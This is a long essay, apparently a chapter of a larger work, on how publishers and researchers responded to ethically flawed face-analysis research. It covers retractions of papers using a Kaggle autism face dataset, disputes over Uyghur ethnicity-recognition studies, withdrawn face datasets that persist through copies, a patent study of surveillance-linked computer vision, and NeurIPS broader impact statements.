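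The repeated photographs inflate that score, but perhaps not by much. The model got 265 of the 280 test pictures right. If 70 of them were repeats that the model remembered, it would still have got 195 of the other 210 right, or 93%. The high score more likely comes from differences between the two halves of the dataset that are unrelated to autism. Bishop pointed out that the children pose at different angles, in different light and with different expressions, which should make any real facial difference harder to detect. High scores on such pictures suggest that the software learned something easier, such as a child's age or the kind of website a photograph came from. Bowyer and colleagues' rule against taking each label's images from a separate source would have excluded these papers in 2020.

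The dataset was popular because researchers had few alternatives. *Hugging Rain Man* (2024) reported only two open collections of autistic children's faces. Collecting pictures properly is slow. For *Artificial Intelligence‐Based Approaches for Autism Screening Using Facial Images*, published in October 2026, researchers got parents' consent, filmed their children at play, and ended up with 162 images of 92 children.

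By late 2025, The Transmitter had found at least 90 publications on Google Scholar that cited some version of the Kaggle set. Twenty-five were in journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Many of the Springer Nature papers appeared in computer science journals or conference volumes, where Kersjes thought people might be less aware of consent and privacy than in paediatrics. But medical and general science journals also accepted such work, including Springer Nature's own *Scientific Reports* in 2025. Springer had never promised to refuse papers of this kind, and the 2020 letter covered only crime. Still, the publisher's reviewers approved dozens of papers with the same basic error after critics had explained it in public.

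### Three early retractions that left the dataset alone

By May 2022 Kaggle had removed Piosenka's files for breaking its terms of service, and he had moved them to Google Drive. Other users posted copies, as also happened with face datasets that their makers withdrew. *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!*, an account of the affair by the pseudonymous critic Smut Clyde, describes one copy that had grown to 3,374 images. A researcher who found a copy would have had no reason to know that Kaggle had taken down the original.

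In May 2023, the publisher Frontiers retracted *Deep Learning for Autism Diagnosis and Facial Analysis in Children* (Hosseini, Beary and colleagues, 2022), a journal version of the 2020 preprint. It was the first leading paper to be retracted. The editors explained in their *Retraction* (2023) that readers had complained about the article's quality and language, and that an expert had found the study design too weak to support its conclusions. They did not mention the source of the photographs or the lack of consent. In 2023, Wiley also retracted two papers that used the dataset, but as part of an unrelated investigation.

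These decisions concerned individual papers, so they gave other editors no reason to look at the data. Three and a half months after the Frontiers retraction, a second Frontiers journal published another paper on classifying autistic children's faces. Frontiers retracted that paper too, but not until 2026.

### Who raised the alarm

In the autumn of 2025 Springer Nature's integrity team was about to investigate one suspicious paper when Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, reported another. He had noticed "tortured phrases" in it, odd substitutes for standard terms that can be a sign of machine-written text. Both papers used Piosenka's pictures. The team concluded that the dataset was unreliable and had been collected without consent, searched the company's publications for every use of it, and contacted other publishers.

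Bishop had meanwhile learned of a paper that cited the dataset and had downloaded the pictures herself. Calli McMurray, a journalist at The Transmitter, counted the publications and questioned IEEE and Wiley. After The Transmitter also contacted Piosenka and Google, the copies that Springer Nature had found on Kaggle disappeared.

A few individuals, a publisher's own staff and a journalist did this work. It was not collective action, because researchers made no joint demand and signed no letter. Smut Clyde credits unnamed "agitators" who pressed publishers to retract, but separate complaints to editors are an ordinary part of science. The people involved achieved far more retractions than the 2020 letter, but they only wanted publishers to apply existing rules to particular papers, while the letter's signatories wanted publishers to refuse a whole class of research.

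Springer Nature would probably have retracted at least one paper without outside help, because its team already had doubts about it. Cabanac's report alerted the team to a second paper that used the same data, which made the dataset the obvious thing to examine. It is harder to tell what prompted the other publishers to act, because they received Springer Nature's warning and the journalist's questions at about the same time.

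### What each publisher did

Springer Nature had retracted five publications when The Transmitter first reported the story, and nearly all 38 by March 2026. It also removed the text of all but one of them, leaving the title, the authors and the retraction notice. Publishers usually leave a retracted paper readable. Springer Nature removed these because the data were sensitive, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*.

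The journal *PLOS One* first republished one article without the children's faces, on 16 December 2025, and took the whole article down a week later. Its editors retracted that paper and a second one on 26 December.

Elsevier was less consistent. Its journal *MethodsX* removed an article by Bidwe, Mishra and colleagues in March 2026 because the study was unreliable and had reprinted images without evidence of consent. A month later, Elsevier's *Heliyon* issued only an expression of concern about a paper with the same problems, even though its editors also suspected that the paper cited irrelevant references and were not satisfied with the authors' explanation.

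IEEE placed expressions of concern on 25 articles, citing ethical issues and "potentially questionable data". This is the weakest response among publishers with that many of the papers.

Frontiers retracted two more papers in May 2026, one in psychology and one about therapy robots. Wiley and the Institution of Engineering and Technology retracted a 2024 article in August. The open-access publisher MDPI retracted and removed articles by Alam, Rashid and colleagues in August, and by Mujeeb Rahman and Subashini and by Akter, Ali and colleagues in October. Most of the editors did not name the dataset, but their descriptions match Piosenka's dataset.

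In March 2026, Medical Brief reported that dozens of papers from other publishers still had no notice of any kind. The six later retractions reduced that number only slightly.

New papers also kept appearing. In June 2026 the Frontiers journal that had made the 2023 retraction published Kaur, Singh and colleagues (2026), *AI-driven neuroanalytic modeling for mental health*. They trained their model on 2,936 faces that they had accessed on Kaggle in January. They cite a different uploader, but the set is so close to Piosenka's in size and layout that it may well be a copy. They report 96.2% accuracy on a test set of 200 pictures. A single test cannot produce that figure, since 192 correct answers make 96% and 193 make 96.5%. An average over several runs could, but a reviewer should have asked how they got it. In September 2026 the preprint *UniAR* (2026) presented tests on 12,381 face images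 from Kaggle and Zenodo, another data-sharing site.

Alvares said that research on facial features and autism had peaked about five years before the retractions. If fewer groups work on the topic now, the retractions did not start that decline.

### The reasons publishers gave

In 2025 and 2026, the editors at PLOS, Elsevier, Wiley, Frontiers and MDPI gave much the same two reasons for retracting the papers: nobody had verified the diagnoses or could show that parents had consented. They did not discuss what might happen to autistic people if schools or governments began to scan children's faces.

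Critics had made that argument. The writer at Autism Answers Back asked what would happen to a child whom the software wrongly flagged, and how insurers would use the software. The question about wrongly flagged children is serious even if the published accuracy is right. Kaur and colleagues report that their model recognises 98.1% of autistic children and wrongly flags 2.8% of others. If about one child in 100 is autistic, an estimate they cite, the model would flag 98 of the 100 autistic children among 10,000, along with about 277 who are not autistic. Nearly three in four of the flagged children would therefore not be autistic.

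Publishers already have procedures for unreliable data and missing consent, and an editor can check both by asking for documents, but no document can show what an insurer will do in ten years. Editors who retract over predicted harm must also defend withholding a result that may be true, which Clark and colleagues and many others would call censorship. Hashemi and Hall retracted their paper on criminal faces in 2020, also for a procedural reason, because it lacked ethics approval.

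There is some evidence that Springer Nature's stated reasons for the retractions were sincere. It searched for papers by dataset, not by topic, and studies that classify autistic children's faces with parental consent have continued to appear.

A study with verified diagnoses and signed consent forms would fix every problem listed in the publishers' notices. But it would strengthen the blogger's objection about harm, because clinics and schools are more likely to buy a tool that works. Researchers who want this kind of work to stop therefore gain little from a retraction over bad data, and the next group can use the notice to see what to fix.

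The notices also leave out a serious flaw, which arises when the photographs of autistic children and the comparison photographs come from different places. *Deep Learning Approach for Screening Autism Spectrum Disorder in Children* used pictures from an autism rehabilitation centre in China, with families' consent, but took its comparison pictures from kindergartens and schools. A model might learn to tell the centre's photographs from the others, yet an editor who checked only diagnosis and consent could accept the study.

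### The delay and the citations

Four of the retracted papers have exact dates for both publication and retraction:

| Journal | Published | Retracted | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontiers in Computational Neuroscience* | 20 January 2022 | 16 May 2023 | 481 |
| *Healthcare Technology Letters* | 8 January 2024 | 17 August 2026 | 952 |
| *Frontiers in Psychology* | 31 August 2023 | 4 May 2026 | 977 |
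| *Frontiers in Robotics and AI* | 6 April 2022 | 15 May 2026 | 1,500 |

The last three took far longer to be retracted than the median of 550 days that Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan found for retracted AI articles. Akter and colleagues' paper was retracted after about five years. The two *PLOS One* papers were retracted in less than a year, but only because the journal had published them in 2025, shortly before the alarm was raised.

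Hosseini and colleagues' article, which of the four was retracted soonest after publication, has 59 citations and about 110,500 views on the journal's website. Both totals include activity after the retraction, so the article had at most 59 citations from the 16 months before it.

During the delay, each published paper also made the dataset look more acceptable to the next group, an effect that citation counts don't measure. One team objected to the retraction of its *PLOS One* paper on recognising emotions in autistic children (*Retraction*, 2025). The team told the editors that it had used the Kaggle data in good faith, following what it considered standard practice in AI and computer science.

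## Ethnicity recognition, withdrawn face datasets and the growth of surveillance research

Lack of consent was also the main argument in a longer campaign, although the campaigners worried more about how police would use the research. Since 2019 Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, has pressed publishers to retract papers that profile Uyghurs, Tibetans and other minorities in China by their DNA or faces. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in the north-west. According to *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*, a report by the US surveillance research firm IPVM, Chinese police widely use software that alerts them when a camera films somebody who looks Uyghur. Huawei, Megvii, Dahua and Hikvision have all offered such products.

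### The campaign against profiling minorities

Moreau first searched the genetics literature and found that more than 20% of the research published on forensic genetics in Chinese populations between 2011 and 2018 focused on Uyghurs, who make up less than 1% of the population. The Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP (2024) reports that he and his group later questioned more than 100 papers. The journal *PLOS One* settled one of these cases within three months, but at least 70 had been under investigation for over two years. Moreau said such delays amount to editorial misconduct.

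Most of the retractions that followed concerned DNA. Retraction Watch (2020), a site that tracks withdrawn papers, reported in August 2020 that an author had asked for a retraction after admitting that his team lacked the ethics approval its article had claimed. *Human Genetics* retracted a paper in December 2021 because its editors doubted the consent process, and its publisher, Springer Nature, had retracted two other papers for similar reasons that August and September (The Intercept, 2021). In February 2024 one journal retracted more than a dozen papers (Sankaran, 2024, *Journal retracts over dozen ‘unethical’ genetic studies conducted in China*).

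Much of this was one group writing to one editor after another. The clearest joint refusal came in August 2021, when eight of the 25 members of a Wiley genetics journal's editorial board resigned. According to The Intercept, the editor-in-chief had first received queries in March about papers on Tibetans, Uyghurs and others, and had been slow to answer them. The publisher MDPI retracted none of the articles Moreau disputed, Pesquisa FAPESP reports, but from mid-2021 it required extra scrutiny of studies involving vulnerable groups.

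Moreau wants publishers to do more than correct single papers, and told IPVM that they should "block certain types of research from China". One publisher replied that it saw no merit in boycotting a whole country's research and would judge each paper separately, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s genetic profiling research faces pushback from academic journals over ethics concerns*. A boycott by nationality would punish researchers who have nothing to do with the police. A rule about consent avoids that problem, because it would apply equally to a study of prisoners in Europe. It also fits the Uyghur case, because people under close police watch cannot easily refuse a researcher who asks for a blood sample or a photograph.

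### The Wiley article on ethnic facial features

*Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, is the best-known of the face papers and appeared in a Wiley data-mining journal in August 2018. The team took more than 7,000 photographs of 300 students aged 18 to 22 at Dalian Minzu University in north-eastern China, of whom 100 were Uyghur, 100 Tibetan and 100 Korean. The researchers compared parts of the face and found that a T-shaped region covering the eyes, nose and mouth was the best guide to ethnicity, with 78% accuracy, compared with 33% for random guessing. They also reported that these regions were unsuitable for recognising individuals, so the method was useful only for sorting people into groups.

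Few people noticed the article until the end of May 2019, when Os Keyes, a doctoral student, posted its abstract on Twitter (Coda Story). Moreau then began asking Wiley to retract it, and Wiley refused in November 2019. It told critics that the article concerned "a specific technology, not any application of that technology", and that face recognition benefits from research on people who are not white.

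Neither argument fits the article well. The researchers did write that face recognition had great potential in border control, customs checks and public security, according to a Reuters story in The Jakarta Post (2021). The diversity argument is sound for software that recognises individuals, which tends to fail more often on groups that are rare in its training data. It does not help defend this study, because the researchers had said that their facial regions could not identify individuals.

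In September 2020 the journal issued an *Expression of Concern* (2020) about the data. In August 2021 Curtin University in Australia, which had employed one of the authors, Wanquan Liu, found that he had obtained neither informed consent nor the required ethics approvals, and asked Wiley to retract the article. Liu had refused to answer some of the allegations and had resigned. IPVM obtained the documents that the authors had sent to Wiley. The students' consent form was unsigned and undated, and did not mention that the researchers meant to identify ethnic groups. The university's approval letter was dated two months after the authors had submitted the study.

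Wiley still did not retract the article. In January 2022 it published a note, also titled *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2022), which removed Curtin's name from the article and stated that Dalian Minzu University had given ethics and consent approval. The note addresses only the missing approval from Curtin and does not discuss the date of the Chinese approval or what the students had been told.

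A third party then told Wiley that images from the same set of photographs, which the authors had dated to 2014, had apparently appeared in a 2010 conference paper and a 2012 master's thesis. In March 2024 the journal published a *Correction to “Expression of Concern”* (2024), which describes this discrepancy and adds that the authors had not helped to explain it. Almost five years after the complaints began, the journal had only strengthened its warning.

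IEEE did retract a different study based on the same faces, because the database no longer existed and the authors had not replied when asked whether the students had consented. Wiley, by contrast, accepted a late letter about consent.

The complaints almost certainly caused Wiley's notices, since nobody had publicly questioned the article in the ten months before Keyes's post. The complaints probably had little effect on policing, because companies were already selling Uyghur recognition and a method tested on students in ideal poses and lighting would have added little.

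### What researchers in the field thought in 2020

In 2020 the journal *Nature* surveyed 480 researchers who worked on facial recognition, computer vision and AI. Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say* reports that 71% thought biometric research on vulnerable populations was or might be unethical. About one in four thought it acceptable with consent.

Respondents were more divided about remedies. A slight majority favoured peer review that covers the ethics of research on people. More than 40% supported closer checks and retractions by journals, and a similar share wanted reviewers to weigh the value of the research. Fewer supported refusing funding or refusing to work with the institutions involved. Just under half thought facial recognition research should need approval from an institutional review board or similar body, but far fewer trusted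 those bodies to do the job.

Only about 15% of these researchers would rule out research on sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity or sexual identity altogether, while over 40% would require informed consent. Most therefore shared Moreau's unease but not his wish to block a type of research. That may be one reason his campaign has won retractions over consent but no general refusal of such research. Anil Jain, a prominent biometrics researcher, warned against letting bad actions "curtail scientific exchange".

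Two-thirds of the survey's respondents were from Europe and North America, so it reveals little about opinion in the Chinese laboratories that produced the disputed papers. It also recorded attitudes when the subject was getting unusual attention, and researchers can disapprove of a practice without changing their own projects.

### Two face datasets and their withdrawal

Facial recognition research depends on large collections of faces, and in 2019 critics forced some of the best known offline. One was MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft Research had released in 2016 with about ten million images, copied from the web, of nearly 100,000 people. Microsoft also distributed the names of 900,000 more people so that others could search for their pictures too. *Microsoft Celeb*, a page by the researcher Adam Harvey for his project Exposing.ai, reports that the "celebrities" included 798 journalists, as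 well as critics of surveillance such as the writer Shoshana Zuboff.

Harvey also found that users of the images included IBM, Huawei, China's National University of Defense Technology and SenseTime, a company that had supplied surveillance technology to the authorities in Xinjiang. The Financial Times reported on his findings in April 2019, and by the end of May Microsoft had closed the dataset's website. Microsoft told the press it did so because "the research challenge is over".

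The Duke MTMC dataset came from cameras on the campus of Duke University in the United States. Its makers built it to test software that tracks several people from one camera to another. They departed from the conditions set by the university's review board by filming outdoors and by publishing the recordings without safeguards. One of them apologised in June 2019, and the dataset's page disappeared.

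One investigator and one newspaper brought about these withdrawals, not a joint demand by researchers. Microsoft and Duke took their datasets down within weeks of the press coverage. This required little of them, because they only had to close a web page and did not have to recall copies that people had already downloaded.

### Copies, derived datasets and trained models

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan measured the effect of the withdrawals in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021). They collected papers that cited the two datasets or known derivatives, and read a sample of about a fifth to see which had used the data. They did the same for a third dataset that its makers had not withdrawn, and analysed nearly 1,000 papers in all.

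| After withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | Duke MTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | Still on two public archives | No copy found |
| Derived datasets still available | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories offering trained models | 20 | None found |
| Uses in papers from 2020, in the sample | 54 | 73 |
| Explanation given | The challenge had ended | An apology for breaking review-board guidelines |

Multiplying the sampled uses by five suggests about 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of Duke MTMC in 2020 alone. These are low estimates, because Peng and colleagues could not find every derivative. In an earlier count, they had found 135 papers that used the Duke data after the takedown, and at least 116 of them relied on derived datasets. Some of the 135 papers appeared at leading conferences.

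A derived dataset often takes little effort to make. For DukeMTMC-ReID, researchers used the original dataset's annotations to crop individual people out of the video frames. This let others test person re-identification, the task of finding the same person in pictures from different cameras. The cropped version became far more popular than the original, and deleting the original did not affect it.

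A pre-trained model is even harder to recall. Anyone who downloads one gets software already trained on the faces, without ever having the photographs. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research with MS-Celeb-1M, but 18 of the 21 repositories that Peng and colleagues examined offered their models under licences that permit commercial use.

A withdrawal can also signal to researchers that they should no longer use the data, but here the signal was weak. Microsoft never said that the collection was unethical, and its own researchers used MS-Celeb-1M in a November 2019 paper and released a smaller version of it. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) cites a review of six prominent withdrawals, in which the makers of three datasets, including both of these, gave no reason when they removed them. Peng and colleagues wanted journals to refuse papers that use withdrawn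 data, and the NeurIPS chairs later searched submissions for such datasets.

Some copies of withdrawn datasets may be worth keeping. Peng and colleagues cite the concern that if a dataset has shaped systems in everyday use, outsiders need access to it to understand how those systems behave. Researchers who study bias have also relied on the images. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists two collections built from MS-Celeb-1M for testing whether software works equally well across racial groups. The makers of one, Racial Faces in the Wild, sorted the faces using race scores from software by Megvii, one of the companies that had offered Uyghur alarms. Controlled access for auditors would meet the need for study better than free downloads, but nobody can impose it on files already on thousands of disks.

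In July 2026, *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi et al., 2026) compared 24 face recognition models, ten of them trained on cleaned versions of MS-Celeb-1M. In October 2026, *How Private is Private?* (2026) used one of those versions to test methods of hiding identity in photographs. The paper acknowledged that nobody had asked the people pictured for consent, and it limited its own release to research. Researchers were still routinely using the data seven years after Microsoft withdrew it.

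The criticism did push researchers towards synthetic faces, which are computer-generated images of people who do not exist. Borsukiewicz and colleagues attribute this search for alternatives to withdrawn datasets and the risk of legal trouble. Models trained on synthetic faces now match those trained on photographs. In their tests of 12 synthetic datasets, the best two ranked recognition systems almost as consistently as real benchmarks do. Using synthetic faces addresses the complaint about consent in training and testing, although the generators themselves are trained on real faces. It does not protect people from being recognised by street cameras, because the finished software is just as accurate.

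### How much computer vision research serves surveillance

The largest attempt to measure the direction of the field is *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* by Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023). *Nature* published a later version in 2025. Kalluri and colleagues collected more than 19,000 papers published between 1990 and 2020 at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the field's leading venue, and 23,000 patents that cited those papers.

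Six people closely read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents, all from pairs in which the paper appeared between 2010 and 2020. They found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans, and only 1% of each dealt exclusively with something else. A computer then searched the full set of patents for words that the readers had linked to surveillance. Of the 1990s papers that any patent had cited, 50% were cited by at least one surveillance patent. For papers from the 2010s, the figure was 79%, and the number of papers cited by surveillance patents had risen more than fivefold.

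The share depends heavily on the word list, which includes "surveillance" and "prison" but also "pedestrian", "street", "office", "hand" and "purchase". A patent for a car that brakes when someone steps into the road would count. Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance broadly, as gathering data that can be connected to people. They checked ten patents for each word and dropped the unreliable words, but a narrower definition, such as police cameras, would probably give a much lower figure than 79%.

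The rise is more reliable than the level, because the same word list was used for both decades. Part of the rise could still be due to patents becoming longer, which would give each more chances to contain a listed word. As a separate check, the typical words in the papers' titles changed from ones such as "edge" and "surfaces" in the 1990s to ones such as "person" and "action" in the 2010s.

The study, whose final version appeared in 2025, cannot show whether researchers turned away from this work after the campaigns, because its trend ends with papers from 2017, before Keyes's post, the dataset withdrawals and the *Nature* survey. Kalluri and colleagues left out papers from 2018 and 2019 because patents take three to four years to follow a paper. The trend could still serve as a baseline for measuring later change.

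### Growth, demand and the years since 2020

Much of the increase before 2018 in CVPR papers cited by surveillance patents comes from the growth of the field. In the 1990s, 664 CVPR papers were cited by patents, and half of them, about 332, were cited by surveillance patents. In the 2010s, 2,327 were cited by patents and 79% of those, about 1,838, by surveillance patents, which is 5.5 times as many. If the share had stayed at half, the number would still have grown to about 1,164, or 3.5 times the earlier figure. A shift towards surveillance explains only the rest. Any campaign judged by the raw number of papers in those years would have seemed to fail, even if it had persuaded many people.

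Demand from governments and companies is the other main explanation, and the cases in this section contain direct evidence of it. Chinese government foundations helped pay for the Wiley article. Huawei offered $5,000 in prizes for a 2019 face recognition contest that distributed MS-Celeb-1M images after Microsoft had closed the dataset's site. Demand also comes from outside China, since the United States produced more of the papers cited in surveillance patents than the next several countries combined. When the customer also funds the research, researchers still have a reason to do the work after a journal refuses to publish it, though they have one fewer outlet.

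A fall in face recognition papers after 2020 would also be hard to interpret. Most recent systems score close to 100% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, which was the standard test for years, so researchers may leave the topic because there is less to discover. Privacy laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation and the Illinois statute on biometric data also make collecting images of real faces legally risky, whatever researchers think about surveillance.

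Research on recognising ethnicity has continued. In March 2022 Biometric Update's *Identifying ethnicity problematic so scientists write 'race recognition' code* described a new system by eight scientists from China, Iraq, Australia and Spain. *Iraqi Kurd or Arab Male Authenticity Detection Based on Facial Feature* (Abdulrahman and Mustafa, 2024) is about telling Kurdish men from Arab men. *3D Human Facial Traits' Analysis for Ethnicity Recognition Using Deep Learning* (Reda and Abbas, 2024) uses three-dimensional faces for a similar purpose. These papers show that journals still accept such work, but not whether there is more or less of it than before 2019.

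Finding out would require repeating the patent study with papers from 2021 and 2022, which are now old enough for most of their patents to have appeared. The share of papers that lead to surveillance patents would be a more useful measure than the number. Searching titles for "face" or "surveillance" would be quicker but would miss many relevant papers. Kalluri and colleagues found papers that define "objects" to include people, and an object-classification paper that never mentions humans in its main text, although its categories include "person sitting". Myra Cheng, a co-author of the study, told 404 Media that this wording makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people.

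## The broader impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020

In March 2018, twelve computer scientists published a blog post, later reissued as a preprint (Hecht, Wilcox et al., 2021), about papers that describe a method and never mention the people it might affect. *It's Time to Do Something* argued that peer review could end this habit. They wrote that their field praised the benefits of its inventions and ignored the drawbacks, as if medical researchers described a treatment without its side effects. In 2020, NeurIPS required everyone who submitted a paper to write about its consequences for society.

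### The 2018 proposal

Hecht and colleagues asked reviewers to insist that papers and grant proposals discuss every reasonable impact, good or bad. They suggested press coverage as a first test of what was reasonable, so that authors should address a harm connected with their work if journalists had written widely about it. Reviewers could start with the next paper in their pile and cite their post as justification.

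One of their examples is a grant proposal for robots that care for older people at home. Applicants would normally write about lower costs and fewer repetitive tasks. Under the new rule, they would also have to discuss the more than one million people who then worked in US home health care, and reviewers would reject a proposal that ignored them.

Hecht and colleagues would publish a paper even if its authors and reviewers agreed that it would do more harm than good. But they wanted researchers who kept choosing harmful projects to struggle to get jobs, tenure or promotion, as plagiarists do. This avoids much of the complaint about censorship, because the findings are still published, but it depends on hiring committees, which a conference does not control.

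Supporters of the rule expected it to change research as well as papers. For instance, an author who had to write about low pay on crowdwork platforms, where people do small online tasks for money, might design a platform that prevents it. For that to happen, the author must notice the harm early enough to change the design and care enough to do so, but a published statement is evidence only that the author noticed the harm at some point before publication.

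### What the conference asked for

In its 2020 call for papers, NeurIPS required authors to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work" and told them to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. The statement had its own section, which did not count towards the page limit. Authors of very theoretical work could write that the question did not apply. The conference's website linked to the 2018 blog post, which is evidence that the proposal influenced the rule.

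NeurIPS dropped the sanction, however. It asked reviewers to check whether each statement was adequate, but promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) cites the organisers' estimate that about 9% of submissions lacked the section. The conference enforced the requirement only for the final versions of accepted papers.

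The call for papers also warned that the conference might reject papers on ethical grounds, and it did reject some through a separate ethics review. An author could reasonably conclude that a vague impact statement was safe and that a frank one might get the paper flagged for ethical concerns.

### Hopes and worries

Prunkl and colleagues compared the requirement with older ones. Ethics boards look mainly at harm to the people who take part in a study, and funders tend to ask about benefits on their forms. NeurIPS asked researchers to consider everyone who might be affected by later uses of their work, and asked explicitly about harm.

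Supporters of the requirement hoped that researchers, who know the limits of their own methods, would notice risks before regulators did, giving policymakers and other scientists more time to respond. Together, the statements might show where the field agreed about risks. Writing them might also make authors reflect and, in time, lead a generation of researchers to choose their projects differently.

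They also worried that the statements would be poor, and that a paragraph of guesses would make a hard subject look easy or falsely reassure readers. Researchers might come to resent the idea of responsible research. Companies had reasons to play down risks in their own employees' papers. Adding a section at the end of a paper might also lead researchers to see ethics as a "tick-box exercise".

A British pilot scheme gave some support to these worries. A public funder asked nanoscience researchers applying for money to list the possible environmental, health and social risks of their projects. Very few wrote about the environment, and none wrote about future effects on society. Most listed minor matters such as laboratory safety, and in interviews these applicants said they had lacked guidance and felt out of their depth. The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other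 disciplines. The funder asked before the research began, when plans could still change, so asking early is not enough to get good answers.

### What authors wrote

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, or about seven sentences. In 185 papers, or 10%, the authors effectively opted out, sometimes with just the words "Not applicable". Opting out was much more common in some subjects than in others:

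| Main subject of the paper | Papers | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All accepted papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

Three-quarters of the theory papers included a statement, although their authors could decline to write one. This is weak evidence in the requirement's favour, because Ashurst and colleagues counted anything longer than 60 words as an attempt at a statement, whatever it said.

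The opt-out rate differed little between types of institution. It was 11% for papers written only by academics, 7% for those written only by company researchers and 9% for joint papers. Statements averaged 182 words in papers whose authors all worked in the United States and 135 words in papers from China. Attitudes to ethics may explain part of this gap, but so may the effort of writing in a second language.

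Within the applications category, the statements in the 96 computer vision papers averaged 166 words. Those in papers on natural language processing (NLP), which deals with text, averaged 223 even without the longest one. Short statements are harder to excuse in computer vision than in theory, because computer vision produces the face recognition and tracking methods that campaigners were already contesting.

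The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. It discusses misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. Few research groups could spare people for such work.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 randomly chosen statements and sorted their contents into themes. The most common was efficiency, in 30% of statements, ahead of bias (24%), robustness (21%) and privacy (19%). Only 10% mentioned the environment, and about 6% mentioned jobs. Many authors treated a faster or more general algorithm as a benefit in itself, without explaining how it would affect people.

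The statements also varied widely in candour. One group wrote, "Our work does not have any negative societal impacts". Another described the benefits of its method but conceded that "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities". A third group worked on polygenic scores, which estimate a person's inherited risk of disease from many genes. It explained that most genetic studies use people of European ancestry, so the scores are more accurate for them and could widen health differences between populations. Only the third group gave readers something they can act on, because it explained who might be worse off and why.

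It is hard to say how many statements described a real harm. Ashurst and colleagues found that the average statement used 4.6 words related to "positive" and 3.6 related to "negative", and that about 80% used at least one of the negative words. This is a crude measure, as they acknowledge, because an author can write "negative" in a sentence that describes no particular harm.

The requirement changed the text of papers a great deal. Nanayakkara and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study of influential machine learning papers, very few of which explicitly discussed benefits or harms to society. Without the rule, most of the 2020 authors would probably not have discussed either.

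### How authors felt about the task

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports an online survey of 50 researchers, about 37 of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS. Most of those who submitted had spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% had written it without help from anyone but their co-authors. More than three-quarters believed reviewers had ignored the statements, and almost 90% said it was unclear how reviewers would judge them.

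Among respondents, 44% thought "broader impact" was the right way to frame the task and 56% did not. One complained of "one more burden" on overworked researchers, and another wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Supporters said the exercise made people reflect. Examples of good statements would have helped, according to 92% of respondents.

The percentages are rough because they come from 50 volunteers recruited through mailing lists and social media, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to respond. But the answers fit the incentives, since an author who thinks nobody will read a section has little reason to spend a day on it, particularly just before a deadline.

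### From a compulsory section to a checklist

The 2021 organisers dropped the compulsory section. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Authors now had to complete a checklist on topics such as limitations, code and data, with a question on whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society. They could answer "no" without risking rejection for it, and the organisers said reviewers should reward honesty about harm.

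A discussion of harm could go anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit. The organisers raised that limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra page to discuss social effects. Ashurst and colleagues pointed out that authors could fill it with something else.

In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched the 2021 NeurIPS papers for phrases such as "societal impact". They found that 768 papers (32.9%) discussed societal impact, compared with 90% that had a real statement in 2020.

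Their search could have missed discussions worded differently. They read a dozen of the 1,566 papers it had passed over and found none, but that is a small sample. Even if the search had missed a discussion in one-fifth of those papers, the true share would be only 46%. A large part of the 2020 writing therefore depended on the requirement. The page limit changed at the same time, so it is impossible to say how much each change contributed to the fall.

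A third is still far more than in earlier years, when almost no one wrote about harm. Supporters of the checklist can also argue that an author who chooses to write about harm is likely to be more sincere than one who is required to.

### How authors accept or deflect responsibility

Liu and colleagues tested that idea indirectly by reading 231 of the statements from 2021 to see whom the authors held responsible for preventing harm. In 33 statements (14%), the authors warned about malicious users, such as people who might make fake videos. In 41 (18%), they warned about uses outside the intended setting. One group wrote that people could use its video method for "a variety of purposes beyond our control". In another 18, the authors said that theoretical work has no effect on society.

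Some authors told practitioners to take care, left the question of impact to future work, or said that their paper only shared the known problems of its subfield. One group wrote that clustering methods in general raise issues of fairness and privacy, and that its own method raised no new ones.

Leaving responsibility to practitioners is partly reasonable. The inventor of a general method for sorting data cannot foresee every use, and a hospital that adopts the method knows its patients better than the inventor does. But the hospital needs to know which of the method's assumptions would lead to harmful errors if they were wrong. Liu and colleagues found that authors who left responsibility to practitioners usually gave them little guidance of this kind.

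The argument about subfields is harder to accept. Suppose 200 papers over ten years take face recognition from a curiosity to something that works on any street camera. Each group can truthfully say that its own paper made little difference, but if every group says so, nobody takes responsibility for the large change they made together. A joint rule on publication is one of the few ways researchers can deal with such a change, yet NeurIPS asked each group only about its own paper.

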